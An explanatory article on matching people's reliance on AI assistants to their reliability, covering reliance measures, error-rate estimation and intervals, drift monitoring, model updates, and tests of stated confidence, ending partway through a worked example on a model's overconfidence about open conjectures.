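# Matching Reliance on an AI Assistant to Its Reliability: Stated Confidence, Error Rates, Approvals and Overrides

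## Trust, reliance and reliability: what has to match

An AI assistant is a program that answers questions, drafts text, writes code or recommends decisions, and some of its output is wrong. For each output, the user has to choose whether to accept it, check it or do the work themselves. Reliance on the assistant is appropriate when the user accepts the output that is right and rejects the output that is wrong. Much of the vocabulary for this problem comes from human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines. Before today's assistants existed, they met the same problem in cockpits, on ships and in factories, where automation worked well enough that people came to depend on it.

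Trust, reliance and reliability are easy to confuse. Trust is what a person expects of the assistant, and reliance is what the person does with its output. Reliability is the share of the assistant's outputs, on a defined kind of task, that match the correct answer or real outcome, which researchers call the ground truth.

### An attitude and a behaviour

*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that much later work starts from, defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. It treats reliance as a behaviour and links the two with a model from social psychology. Beliefs about the machine shape an attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to action if circumstances allow. Circumstances often prevent the action. An operator may trust an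 automatic controller and still work by hand, because there is no time to engage it or because engaging it takes more effort than it saves.

People can also rely on advice from someone they don't trust. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a bank customer who may distrust the adviser but still conclude that following the advice is the best option. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) states that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance when time pressure, perceived risk or self-confidence affects the decision.

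In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley named two ways of getting reliance on automation wrong, misuse and disuse. Misuse is overreliance, which can bias people's decisions or lead them to stop monitoring properly. Disuse is neglect or underuse. They blamed much of it on false alarms, since designers often set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the danger is. Lee and See give examples of both. Pilots who trusted their autopilot failed to take over as it crashed an Airbus A320. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Their example of disuse is from paper mills, where some operators rejected automated controllers and undermined the benefits.

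In current research on AI advice, overreliance usually means accepting a wrong output, and underreliance usually means rejecting a right one. These terms are narrower than misuse and disuse, which describe how someone works with a machine over time. They can describe a single decision, so researchers can count instances.

Trust has its own ways of failing to match. Lee and See call trust calibrated when its level corresponds to what the automation can do; too much is overtrust, too little is distrust. They add resolution, meaning how finely trust tracks differences in capability, and specificity, meaning whether trust attaches to particular functions and moments or only to the system as a whole. An operator can have the right level of trust on average and no idea which mode tends to fail. (All of this concerns the person's attitude. Whether the assistant's own stated confidence is calibrated,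 or discriminates between its right and wrong answers, is a separate matter.)

*Quantifying Calibration* (Goroza, McCarthy-Bui and colleagues, 2025) presents a game that measures trust, reliance and capability separately. The player sorts puzzle pieces on a conveyor belt alongside a robot called Otto and can hand over none, some or all of the work. The researchers set Otto's capability at 20%, 50% or 80%, and the belt stops every 20 pieces so that the player can report how far they trust it. This design can show whether players rely on Otto as much as its capability warrants, but not whether they rely on it on the right occasions, because Otto only misses pieces and never sorts one wrongly. Matching reliance to reliability is harder when an assistant gives wrong answers in the same format as right ones.

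### The four cases

Each output is right or wrong, and the person accepts or rejects it. That gives four cases.

| | Output is right | Output is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Person accepts** | Correct acceptance | Overreliance |
| **Person rejects** | Underreliance | Correct rejection |

Two rates summarise the table. The first is the share of right outputs accepted (correct acceptances divided by all right outputs). The second is the share of wrong outputs accepted (overreliance cases divided by all wrong outputs). Perfectly appropriate reliance means 100% on the first and 0% on the second. Neither rate means much alone, since a person who accepts everything scores 100% on the first. The gap between them indicates an ability to tell right outputs from wrong ones.

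Filling in the table requires a ground truth, which some tasks lack. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) points out that personal and moral questions may have no objectively correct answer. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, raise the same difficulty for generative AI, whose output often has no fixed ground truth and can be correct to varying degrees. A summary with one false sentence, for example, is only partly correct. Someone has to decide what counts as an error before sorting such outputs into the four cases.

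### Why matching totals is not enough

Suppose an assistant is right on 80 of 100 items. Accepting 80 of its outputs does not necessarily mean that a user has matched reliance to reliability. Of the four users below, three accept exactly 80.

| User | Right accepted | Wrong accepted | Right rejected | Wrong rejected | Correct calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts 80 at random | 64 | 16 | 16 | 4 | 68 |
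| Accepts everything | 80 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| Accepts the right 80 | 80 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 100 |
| Accepts 80, rejects only right ones | 60 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 60 |

The random user's figures are expected averages. This user accepts 80% of the 80 right outputs, which is 64, and rejects 20% of the 20 wrong ones, which is 4. A user who accepts 80 outputs can make anywhere from 60 to 100 correct calls. The random user accepts as many outputs as are right, yet makes fewer correct calls (68) than the user who never rejects anything (80).

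That last result is general. Write *r* for the share of outputs that are right and *a* for the share the user accepts. Schoeffer and colleagues show that a user who cannot tell right from wrong can expect a share of correct calls equal to

*a* × *r* + (1 − *a*) × (1 − *r*).

If the assistant is right more than half the time, this rises steadily with *a* to a maximum of *r* at *a* = 1. Blind rejection therefore never helps on average, because it discards more right outputs than wrong ones.

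To do better than accepting everything, the user has to reject more wrong outputs than right ones. If 80 outputs are right and 20 are wrong, a user who catches 10 of the wrong ones can reject at most 9 of the right ones. As the assistant improves, there are fewer wrong outputs to catch, so the user has less room to reject right ones by mistake. At 90% reliability, a user who accepts fewer than 80 of 100 outputs cannot do better than accepting everything, however good their judgement, because they reject more than 20 outputs and only 10 are wrong.

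This arithmetic rests on two assumptions. The first is that a correct rejection is a success. That is safe to assume for yes-or-no questions, where rejecting a wrong answer leaves the right one, but on an open-ended task the user still has to produce the right answer. The second is that all mistakes are equally bad. If one wrong acceptance does as much harm as fifty needless rejections, accepting everything may be a terrible policy even though it results in the fewest mistakes.

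Researchers disagree about which of these users relies appropriately. Schoeffer and colleagues define overreliance by totals, as accepting a larger share of the assistant's advice than is correct. By that definition, the random user neither over-relies nor under-relies. If each item is judged separately, the same user over-relies 16 times and under-relies 16 times. Others judge reliance by the result. Schemmer and colleagues cite an argument by Wang and co-authors that always relying on automation is appropriate if it is 99% reliable and the person is only 50% reliable. The disagreement depends largely on whether anyone could detect the errors. If the errors are random, with no pattern a person could learn, Schemmer and colleagues accept that it is best to follow whichever of the two performs better on average. If some errors are systematic, judging case by case can give better results, and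 the item-by-item standard becomes a sensible goal.

People do not always match their reliance on an AI to its reliability. Schoeffer and colleagues reanalysed a 2021 experiment by Liu and co-authors on explanations, in which the AI was right about 67% of the time. In the condition with static explanations, participants accepted 86% of its recommendations and were right on 61.5% of their final decisions, worse than the AI alone. These figures imply that they accepted about 85% of the right recommendations and about 87% of the wrong ones, so whether they accepted a recommendation carried essentially no information about whether it was right.

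Small tests can also make a user's reliance look better than it is. Schoeffer and colleagues calculate that if an assistant is right on 7 of 10 items and a user accepts 7 of its answers at random, the user has an 18% chance of scoring higher than the assistant.

### Answer first, then see the advice

A person can accept correct advice without relying on it. If a doctor has already spotted a tumour and the AI then reports it, the doctor's agreement is little evidence of how they treat the AI's advice. To address this, Schemmer and colleagues use a procedure from research on human advisers, in which the person answers alone, sees the advice, and then may revise. The first answer shows what the person would have done without help.

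A yes-or-no question has eight possible combinations of first answer, advice and final answer. Schemmer and colleagues leave out the four in which the first answer and the advice agree, because when the person then keeps that answer, an observer can't tell whether they relied on the assistant or on themselves. They calculate two ratios from the other four.

- **Relative AI reliance (RAIR):** of the cases where the person was wrong at first and the advice was right, the share in which the person switched to the right answer.
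- **Relative self-reliance (RSR):** of the cases where the person was right at first and the advice was wrong, the share in which the person kept the right answer.

Both run from 0 to 1, and 1 is ideal. In the earlier example, the assistant is right on 80 of 100 items. We now assume that these items are yes-or-no questions and that the user alone gets 72 right.

| First answer | Advice | Items | Final answer |
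|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 60 | Keeps it on all 60 |
| Wrong | Right | 20 | Switches on 10, refuses on 10 |
| Right | Wrong | 12 | Keeps it on 9, gives way on 3 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 8 | Keeps it on all 8 |

RAIR is 10 out of 20, or 50%, and RSR is 9 out of 12, or 75%. The four-case table would instead show 70 of the 80 right outputs accepted, or 87.5%, although the user was already right on 60 of those. It would also show 11 wrong outputs accepted, but the advice caused only 3 of those mistakes. The user would have got the other 8 wrong anyway. In their review of the field, Raees and Papangelis find that researchers classify such shared mistakes differently. An older convention counts them as overreliance, while Schemmer's ratios exclude them, so two studies can report different levels of overreliance for the same behaviour.

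The user in the example finishes with 79 right answers, up from 72 alone but one short of the assistant's 80. To outscore the assistant, the user would have to keep a right answer against wrong advice (9 times here) more often than they reject right advice (10 times).

Schemmer and colleagues tried the method on 200 people recruited online, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each person saw 16 reviews, chosen so that the AI was right on exactly half. One group saw only the AI's verdict, while the other also saw highlighting on the words that had influenced it. RAIR was 29.6% without the highlighting and 38.9% with it, a difference at the edge of statistical significance (p = 0.05). RSR barely changed, from 71.9% to 69.5%. Both groups mostly kept their own answers, even when they were wrong and the AI was right. This is a lot of underreliance, though people do little better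 than chance at this task and the AI was wrong far more often than its usual 14%.

A study needs both ratios because an intervention can raise one and lower the other. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations containing examples raised RAIR compared with explanations that listed influential features, and lowered RSR compared with no explanation. The confidence intervals were wide, but the results show people taking more good advice and giving up more of their own correct answers. A single combined score can hide such differences. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons, but they did not measurably help participants spot errors. Participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them.

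Asking people to answer before they see the AI's advice changes the task. A person who has committed to an answer may anchor on it, and Schemmer and colleagues suspect that this lowered RAIR in their experiment. Earlier research they cite suggests that working alone first can reduce overreliance, so measuring reliance this way may also improve it. In an experiment by Tejeda and co-authors, which Schoeffer and colleagues reanalysed, people who answered first followed the AI less often than people who saw its advice from the start, and made less accurate final decisions. Most everyday use of an assistant also has no first answer to record. One substitute is to estimate what people would have answered from the answers of a separate group who did the same items without AI. Otherwise, the two acceptance rates from the four-case table can still be used, though some acceptances are cases where the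 person would have given the same answer without the AI.

### Why a trust questionnaire cannot replace behaviour

Asking people how much they trust the assistant is far easier than measuring their reliance through behaviour, but Raees and Papangelis object that a person may give a high rating to a system that simply agrees with them, whether or not it is correct. They searched for studies that measured appropriate reliance through behaviour, and only 22 of 729 search results qualified. Twenty of those used an answer-first or multi-step design. Some behavioural measures also leave out whether the AI was right, including the share of decisions on which the user agrees with the AI, the share on which the user switches to its answer, and approval rates.

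In the hotel-review experiment, RAIR differed by nine percentage points between the conditions with and without highlighting, but average trust ratings were almost the same (4.40 with it and 4.45 without, on a seven-point scale). The trust questionnaire alone would therefore have missed the highlighting's effect on reliance. Individual differences in trust did predict behaviour, but weakly (standardised coefficients of 0.06 for RAIR and −0.05 for RSR). People who trusted the AI more took more of its right advice but also abandoned more of their own right answers, so raising trust would have improved RAIR and worsened RSR.

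*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a stronger link, with a correlation of 0.425 between scores on a trust scale and the tendency to follow AI advice. Squaring the correlation shows that the scale accounted for about 18% of the variation in following advice. That is respectable for a questionnaire, but following advice is not the same as following it when it is right. Ratings also help explain why people act as they do. One participant in the study wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed."

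An older result gives stronger reason to doubt the questionnaires. Lee and See describe a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman that used a scale of "complacency", a general tendency to trust automation. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, people who scored high on complacency detected 53.4% of its failures, while those who scored low detected 18.7%. An employer who chose low scorers as monitors would have chosen the people who missed more failures.

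Behavioural figures from one group of people and one task do not always apply to others. Twenty of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed tested lay people or crowd workers, and many set tasks outside the participants' expertise. An acceptance rate from lay people judging hotel reviews is a poor guide to how radiologists or programmers treat advice in their own field. A team that wants to know how its members treat advice has to collect a four-case table on its own work.

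## Estimating how often the assistant is wrong

In practice a team has to estimate the assistant's reliability, which the examples so far treated as known. Teams usually grade a random sample of the assistant's outputs on their own work, then work out how far the resulting error rate could be off. Two hundred graded outputs give a usable estimate of how often common errors occur, but a very poor one for rare errors.

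### Deciding what counts as an error

Graders need a written definition of an error before they start, or each will apply their own. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) had a language model write notes from transcripts of primary-care consultations, and recruited 50 doctors to grade the notes sentence by sentence. A sentence in the note with no support in the transcript counted as a hallucination, and a clinically relevant sentence in the transcript that the note left out counted as an omission. Either kind of error was major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or management if left uncorrected, and minor otherwise. Two doctors reviewed each sentence, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements.

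Of 12,999 note sentences, 191 (1.47%) were hallucinations, 84 of them major. The notes omitted 1,712 of 49,590 transcript sentences (3.45%), and 286 of those omissions were major. The percentages look low partly because they count sentences. A doctor signs a whole note, and the 450 notes had 370 major errors between them, or about 0.8 per note. (That average covers 18 versions of the prompt and workflow, some much worse than others.)

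The unit to count is whatever the user accepts or rejects as a whole, such as a note, an answer or a code change. Reporting major errors separately also helps, because deciding later how much to check depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

### Drawing and grading the sample

The sample should come from a log of everything the assistant produced, including outputs that users rejected. A random-number generator should pick the items, because one day's outputs, or the ones somebody remembers, are not a random sample. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, for example, used a random sample of 100 emergency visits and compared each AI summary with the original clinician's note.

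Graders should not see how confident the assistant was. A grader who reads "95% sure" next to an answer may check it less carefully and miss an error. The estimated error rate is then too low, and the assistant's confidence looks more justified than it is. For the same reason, graders should not see whether the user accepted the output.

A team needs to count errors separately for each type of task. If half of an assistant's work is summaries, 30% is looking things up and 20% is calculation, a team that grades 200 outputs in those proportions will grade 100 summaries, 60 lookups and 40 calculations.

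| Task | Graded | Wrong | Error rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 100 | 3 | 3% | 1.0% to 8.5% |
| Look-ups | 60 | 3 | 5% | 1.7% to 13.7% |
| Calculations | 40 | 8 | 20% | 10.5% to 34.8% |
| All | 200 | 14 | 7% | 4.2% to 11.4% |

The overall error rate of 7% doesn't describe any of the three tasks well. A user who treated calculations as 93% reliable would be badly wrong. If the team grades extra calculations to estimate their error rate more precisely, it has to weight each task's rate by that task's actual share of the work when combining them.

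### Putting an interval around the rate

Another random sample of 200 would probably not contain exactly 14 errors. The interval in the last column shows which true error rates fit the sample reasonably well. It comes from a formula that Edwin Wilson published in 1927. With *p* for the observed rate, *n* for the sample size and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the two ends are

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*).

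For *p* = 0.07 and *n* = 200, this gives an interval from 4.2% to 11.4%. Halving the width takes about four times as many graded outputs. With 56 errors in 800 outputs, the error rate is still 7%, and the interval runs from 5.4% to 9.0%.

The simpler textbook formula, *p* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), gives a similar range here, 3.5% to 10.5%, but it fails on small samples. If an assistant gets 20 out of 20 right, the formula gives an error rate of exactly 0% with no margin of error. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested several formulas on simulated data where they knew the true rate. With 100 questions, the textbook formula's "95%" intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Wilson's formula or a simple Bayesian interval, both of which standard statistical software can compute.

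All these formulas assume that errors are independent. Ten answers about the same contract violate that assumption, because if the assistant misreads the contract, it can get all ten wrong. Bowyer and colleagues find that intervals that ignore this clustering are too narrow. The easiest remedy is to sample only one output per document or conversation.

### When the sample contains no errors

Suppose the 200 outputs include no major errors. If the true rate of major errors is *p*, the chance of finding none in *n* outputs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. For *n* = 200, the team can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1.5%.

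For an assistant that produces 1,000 outputs a week, an upper bound of 1.5% allows for up to 15 major errors a week. Lowering the bound to one in 1,000 would take 3,000 graded outputs without a major error. If the true rate is one in 1,000, a sample of 200 will contain no major errors 82% of the time. Random sampling therefore cannot provide reassurance about rare, ruinous errors, such as deleting a database. A team can build difficult cases that invite such an error, which may reveal that the assistant can make it, but not how often it does so in ordinary work.

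Drug-safety researchers have long faced the same arithmetic. When a trial reports no harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the investigators looked and how many patients they followed. Thoroughness matters just as much for an assistant, since 200 skimmed outputs are much weaker evidence than 200 checked ones. The true rate may also be far below the upper bound. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule can make unobserved side effects look more frequent than they are.

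### The errors that users happen to check

Many teams already have a log of mistakes that users caught, but it can give a misleading error rate. Suppose an assistant produces 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are wrong, so the true error rate is 10%. Users check the 200 that look suspicious and find 60 errors. Dividing 60 by the 200 checked outputs gives 30%, while dividing it by all 1,000 gives 6%.

The 30% estimate is too high because users chose to check outputs that were more likely to be wrong, and the 6% estimate is too low because every unchecked output is counted as correct. The 800 unchecked outputs contain 40 errors, a rate of 5%, but the log doesn't record those errors.

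Medical researchers call this verification bias. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, illustrate it with an imaginary screening programme for 500 patients. The scan looks abnormal in 100 patients, 75 of whom have a biopsy, and 50 of those have cancer. Of the 400 with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, and 5 of those have cancer. Among patients with a biopsy, the scan found 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. But if, for each scan result, cancer is as common in patients without a biopsy as in those with one, there are about 67 cancers in the abnormal group and 50 in the normal group, so the scan found only 57% of them.

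The same correction works for an assistant if someone checks a random sample of the outputs that nobody suspected. Say the team grades 100 of the 800 and finds 5 wrong. That scales up to 40 errors, and adding the 60 known errors gives 100 in 1,000, the correct rate. The estimate is still rough, because 5 in 100 has an interval of about 2.2% to 11.2%, so the overall rate could be anywhere from 7.7% to 14.9%. Cronin and Vickers show how much one case can change such an estimate. In their example, finding one cancer instead of two among the 40 biopsied patients with normal scans raises the scan's corrected success rate from 77% to 87%.

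Both groups must also be checked equally carefully. If users investigate suspicious outputs thoroughly and a grader only glances at the rest, the grader will miss errors there, and users' suspicions will seem more accurate than they are. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes the same problem in medicine, where doctors confirm positive results with a better test than negative ones and so overestimate the scan's accuracy.

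### Grading without a clear right answer

There may be nothing to check a strategy memo or a piece of legal advice against. The nearest substitute is to have two experts grade it independently and a third settle disagreements, as in the medical-notes study. It helps to report how often the first two disagree, because if they split on 15% of outputs, a change in the error rate from 7% to 5% may be mostly due to a change of graders. *Expert Evaluation and Consensus on GPT-4o Summaries of Clinical Letters* was designed to measure this kind of agreement, because automated scores often miss clinical relevance and safety. Two experts can still agree and be wrong, either because they share a mistaken belief or because neither looked up an invented detail.

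Cheaper evidence comes from what happens to the output afterwards.

| Evidence | Errors it misses | Right outputs it counts as wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Later corrections | Those nobody noticed, or has noticed yet | Changes of style or of plan |
| Reverted work, such as code someone undoes | Wrong work that stays in place, or that someone patches without reverting | Good work that the team no longer needs |
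| User complaints | Plausible errors, and those of users who don't bother to report | Right answers that users disliked or disbelieved |

A graded sample can show how much to trust these signals. Suppose users later correct 6 of the 14 wrong outputs in the sample of 200, and 4 of the 186 right ones. The correction rate is then 5%, close to the true error rate of 7%, even though users leave more than half of the errors uncorrected. If the correction rate later drops to 3%, the assistant may have improved, or people may have stopped reading its work carefully. Only a new graded sample can show which happened. For similar reasons, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulatory guidance on drugs advises against using voluntary reports to estimate how common a side effect is.

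### Why a published score is a poor substitute

An error rate applies only to the model, instructions, tasks and definition of error used to measure it. Taking a rate from a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) is less work, but that rate may not match the assistant's error rate in use. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for reporting studies of medical summaries, cites published hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6%, a range so wide that a hospital could use it to support almost any decision. The checklist also cites a review of 30 studies, only two of which tested their system on data from other institutions or patient populations.

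Changing the prompt alone can substantially change the error rate. When Asgari and colleagues rewrote their prompt, major omissions across 25 notes fell from 24 to 10 and major hallucinations from 4 to 1. When they instead had the model extract a list of facts before writing the note, major hallucinations rose from 4 to 25.

Bowyer and colleagues add that the large public benchmarks mostly contain fairly simple tasks that many models have already mastered, and represent practical work poorly. A benchmark can still help a team choose which assistants to try, but it doesn't show how often the chosen one will misread the team's contracts.

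### Tracking the rate over time

An estimate also goes out of date, because the assistant's users, their requests, the documents it searches and the model itself all change. The simplest way to notice is to grade a small random sample of answers every week and plot the number of errors.

Suppose the team grades 50 outputs a week. At an error rate of 7%, it should expect 3.5 errors a week, with a standard deviation of about 1.8. A common rule for such charts triggers an alarm at three standard deviations above the average, which here means nine or more errors in a week. A run of moderately bad weeks may not trigger that alarm. A cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up the excess errors across weeks. Each week the team adds the number of errors to the previous sum, subtracts 5, and resets the sum to zero if it is negative. The alarm is triggered when the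 sum reaches 6. The 5 is roughly midway between the 3.5 errors expected at the old rate and the 7 expected if the rate doubled.

| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in 50 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Running sum | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 6 |

No single week reaches nine errors, but the sum sets off the alarm in week 8. With these settings, a false alarm occurs about once every six years if the rate stays at 7%, and a doubling to 14% takes three or four weeks to detect on average. The nine-error rule is slightly slower to detect the doubling and produces more than twice as many false alarms. A lower threshold would catch changes sooner but cause more false alarms. Every monitoring scheme has to make that trade-off, as Xie (2026) explains in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*.

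### Starting again when the model changes

After an alarm, or an update the team knows about, the old figures no longer describe the current system. Xie argues that earlier calibration guarantees may then have to lapse until someone rebuilds them for the new conditions. An earlier error count may have to lapse too. Suppose 8 of the first 50 outputs after an update are wrong. Adding them to the earlier 14 errors in 200 gives a rate of 8.8%, which describes neither version. The team's only evidence so far about the new version is those 50 outputs, which give a rate of 16% with a wide interval of 8.3% to 28.5%.

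A team can learn faster how often a new version of the assistant is wrong by running it on tasks the team has already graded. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, recommends testing each update on a fixed set of old requests and a set of new ones. It also proposes measuring the share of requests on which the type of outcome changes, for example from answering to refusing. This measure does not count right answers that become wrong, so someone has to grade the answers as well.

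The grades on individual tasks matter even when the overall error rate falls. Suppose the old version was wrong on 14 of 200 tasks and the new one is wrong on 10. If the new version fixed 12 of the old errors, then 8 of its 10 errors are new, on tasks where users had learned to trust the assistant. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, measure this with a compatibility score, the share of cases the old version got right that the new one also gets right. In this example, the score is 178 out of 186, or about 96%.

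Researchers used an online game to test how incompatible updates affect people. Players decided whether objects were defective, with recommendations from an AI called Marvin that was right 80% of the time. For each object, a player could accept Marvin's answer, gaining 4 cents if it was right and losing 16 if it was wrong, or pay for a perfect answer and neither gain nor lose money. Accepting every recommendation also earned nothing on average. To make money, players had to work out which objects Marvin got wrong, and these fit a simple rule such as "blue squares".

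Halfway through the 150 rounds, Marvin's accuracy rose to 85%. Players earned more when the update introduced no new kinds of error. When it introduced new kinds, they did worse than a group whose Marvin stayed at 80%, because they were penalized for mistakes while they learned the new pattern of errors. A more accurate assistant can therefore make its users less successful, at least for a while. We don't know how large this effect would be in an office, because Marvin's errors were more regular than a real assistant's and players could not judge the objects unaided.

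Retraining an assistant can easily introduce errors on cases it used to get right, even when its overall performance improves. Bansal and colleagues trained simple classifiers on 200 examples for three high-stakes prediction tasks, then retrained them on 5,000. The retrained versions all performed better overall, but they got only 40% to 76% of the cases right that the earlier versions had predicted correctly, a measure the study calls compatibility. Adding a penalty for new errors during training raised compatibility, and the initial gains came with little loss of accuracy.

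### Changes that nobody announces

Users often learn of a change late or not at all. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) describes three bugs in the systems that run its Claude models, which made some answers worse in August and early September 2025. The first bug, starting on 5 August, sent about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong kind of server. A routine change on 29 August made this far more common, and it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, on 31 August. Another bug occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The third interfered with how the model chose its next word.

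About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, had at least one message sent to the wrong server. Some were affected much more than others because follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first. Anthropic reports that early complaints looked like normal variation in user feedback, and that its own evaluations did not detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

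A user checking a weekly sample would also have missed the start of the misrouting. Even if every misrouted request had failed, misrouting 0.8% of requests would have raised a 7% error rate to only 7.7%. When 16% of requests were misrouted, the error rate could have reached 22%, but only users who sampled at that time would have seen the increase.

In a similar case in 2026, three separate changes made Claude Code worse, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published that April. On 4 March the company reduced how long the model reasons by default, and told users so in a dialog box. On 26 March a bug began to discard the model's earlier reasoning in any session that had been idle for over an hour. On 16 April the company added an instruction to keep answers short, which hurt the quality of the model's code. Weeks of internal testing had shown no harm,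 but a broader evaluation later found a 3% drop. By 20 April the company had reversed or fixed all three changes.

If a 3% drop means three more errors per hundred, a rise from 7% to 10% would average exactly five errors a week in the chart above. The running sum would then have no upward trend, and the alarm could take months. Detecting small declines requires larger samples, or a fixed set of tasks that the team reruns often.

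Users can also detect that a model has changed without grading its answers. Some APIs, the connections through which software sends requests to a model, return the probabilities the model gave to possible next words. These probabilities vary slightly between identical requests, but a lasting shift suggests that the model has changed. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the letter "x" to 189 model services every hour for over four months and looked for such shifts. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 services at seven of the ten providers, and none at OpenAI. Two of the providers they asked said they could not share details, and two others did not reply.

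The test costs about 14 cents a year per service, but it can't show whether the answers got better or worse, so it works best as a signal to grade a fresh sample. It also covers only the model behind the API. In the 2026 case, the problem was in the Claude Code product and the API was unaffected, so a team that watches for drift has to run its test tasks through the same application and settings that its members use.

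## Testing whether the assistant's stated confidence can be used

An error rate of 7% describes a type of task, but users must decide whether to rely on each output. Most assistants will state a probability that an answer is right if asked. If answers with low stated probabilities tend to be wrong more often, users know which outputs to check first. A team can test this on the sample it has already graded, provided it recorded the assistant's stated confidence in each output and hid it from the graders.

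### Calibration and discrimination

Let *C* be the stated confidence in an output, and let *Z* be 1 if the output is right and 0 if it is wrong. Confidence is calibrated if, at every level *c* that the assistant uses,

P(*Z* = 1 | *C* = *c*) = *c*.

If an assistant's confidence is calibrated, 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence are right. Its confidence discriminates if right answers tend to get higher figures than wrong ones, whatever those figures are. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* that an assistant can have calibration without discrimination. If it is right on 93% of outputs and states 93% every time, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify which outputs are wrong.

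The table below uses the earlier sample of 200 outputs, 14 of them wrong, with invented confidence figures added. The last column gives Wilson intervals.

| Stated confidence | Outputs | Right | Share right | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 120 | 116 | 96.7% | 91.7% to 98.7% |
| 95% | 50 | 46 | 92.0% | 81.2% to 96.8% |
| 90% | 30 | 24 | 80.0% | 62.7% to 90.5% |

**Expected calibration error (ECE)** is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of outputs that are correct. Computing it means sorting the outputs into bins by confidence, finding the gap in each bin, and averaging the gaps, weighted by the number of outputs in each bin. Here the ECE is (120 × 0.0233 + 50 × 0.03 + 30 × 0.10) ÷ 200, or about 0.037.

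ECE does not measure discrimination, so an assistant that always stated 93% confidence would have an ECE of zero on this sample. ECE also depends on how answers are grouped into bins. Suppose answers given at 81% confidence are right 89% of the time, and answers given at 89% are right 81% of the time. A bin with equal numbers of both has no calibration error, even though the answers given with higher confidence are right less often. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) treats ECE as a secondary measure for these reasons.

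**AUROC** (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right output has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The sample contains 186 × 14 = 2,604 pairs of a right and a wrong output. Counted this way, the right output has higher confidence in 1,832 of them, so AUROC is 0.70. The 30 outputs given at 90% are 15% of the work and contain 6 of the 14 errors. AUROC depends only on how confidence ranks the outputs, so halving every confidence would leave it unchanged.

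**The Brier score** is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, (*C* − *Z*)², so lower is better. It reflects both calibration and discrimination, and an assistant gets its best expected score by stating the true probability. But the score depends heavily on how hard the task is. When errors are rare, a useful signal can score almost the same as a useless one. The sample scores 0.064, for example, while a constant confidence of 93% would score 0.065. It helps to report all three measures, along with the score for always stating the average accuracy.

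### A worked example: 87 open conjectures

*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra on research mathematics. In August 2026 the model listed 100 conjectures in geometric analysis and gave its probability of solving each one, always at least 50%. It then spent about three weeks attempting them. The researchers excluded eight problems that already had solutions, two that the model solved only because their wording left out a condition, and three that had no clear true-or-false form.

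The model solved nine of the remaining 87, with proofs that the proof checker Lean accepted. Its success rate was 0.103, and the mean stated probability was 0.617.

| Stated probability | Problems | Mean stated | Expected solutions | Solved | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.59 | 42 | 0.525 | 22.05 | 2 | 20.05 |
| 0.60–0.69 | 19 | 0.621 | 11.80 | 1 | 10.80 |
| 0.70–0.79 | 17 | 0.724 | 12.31 | 3 | 9.31 |
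| 0.80–0.89 | 8 | 0.825 | 6.60 | 3 | 3.60 |
| 0.90–0.99 | 1 | 0.900 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 |
| All | 87 | 0.617 | 53.66 | 9 | 44.66 |

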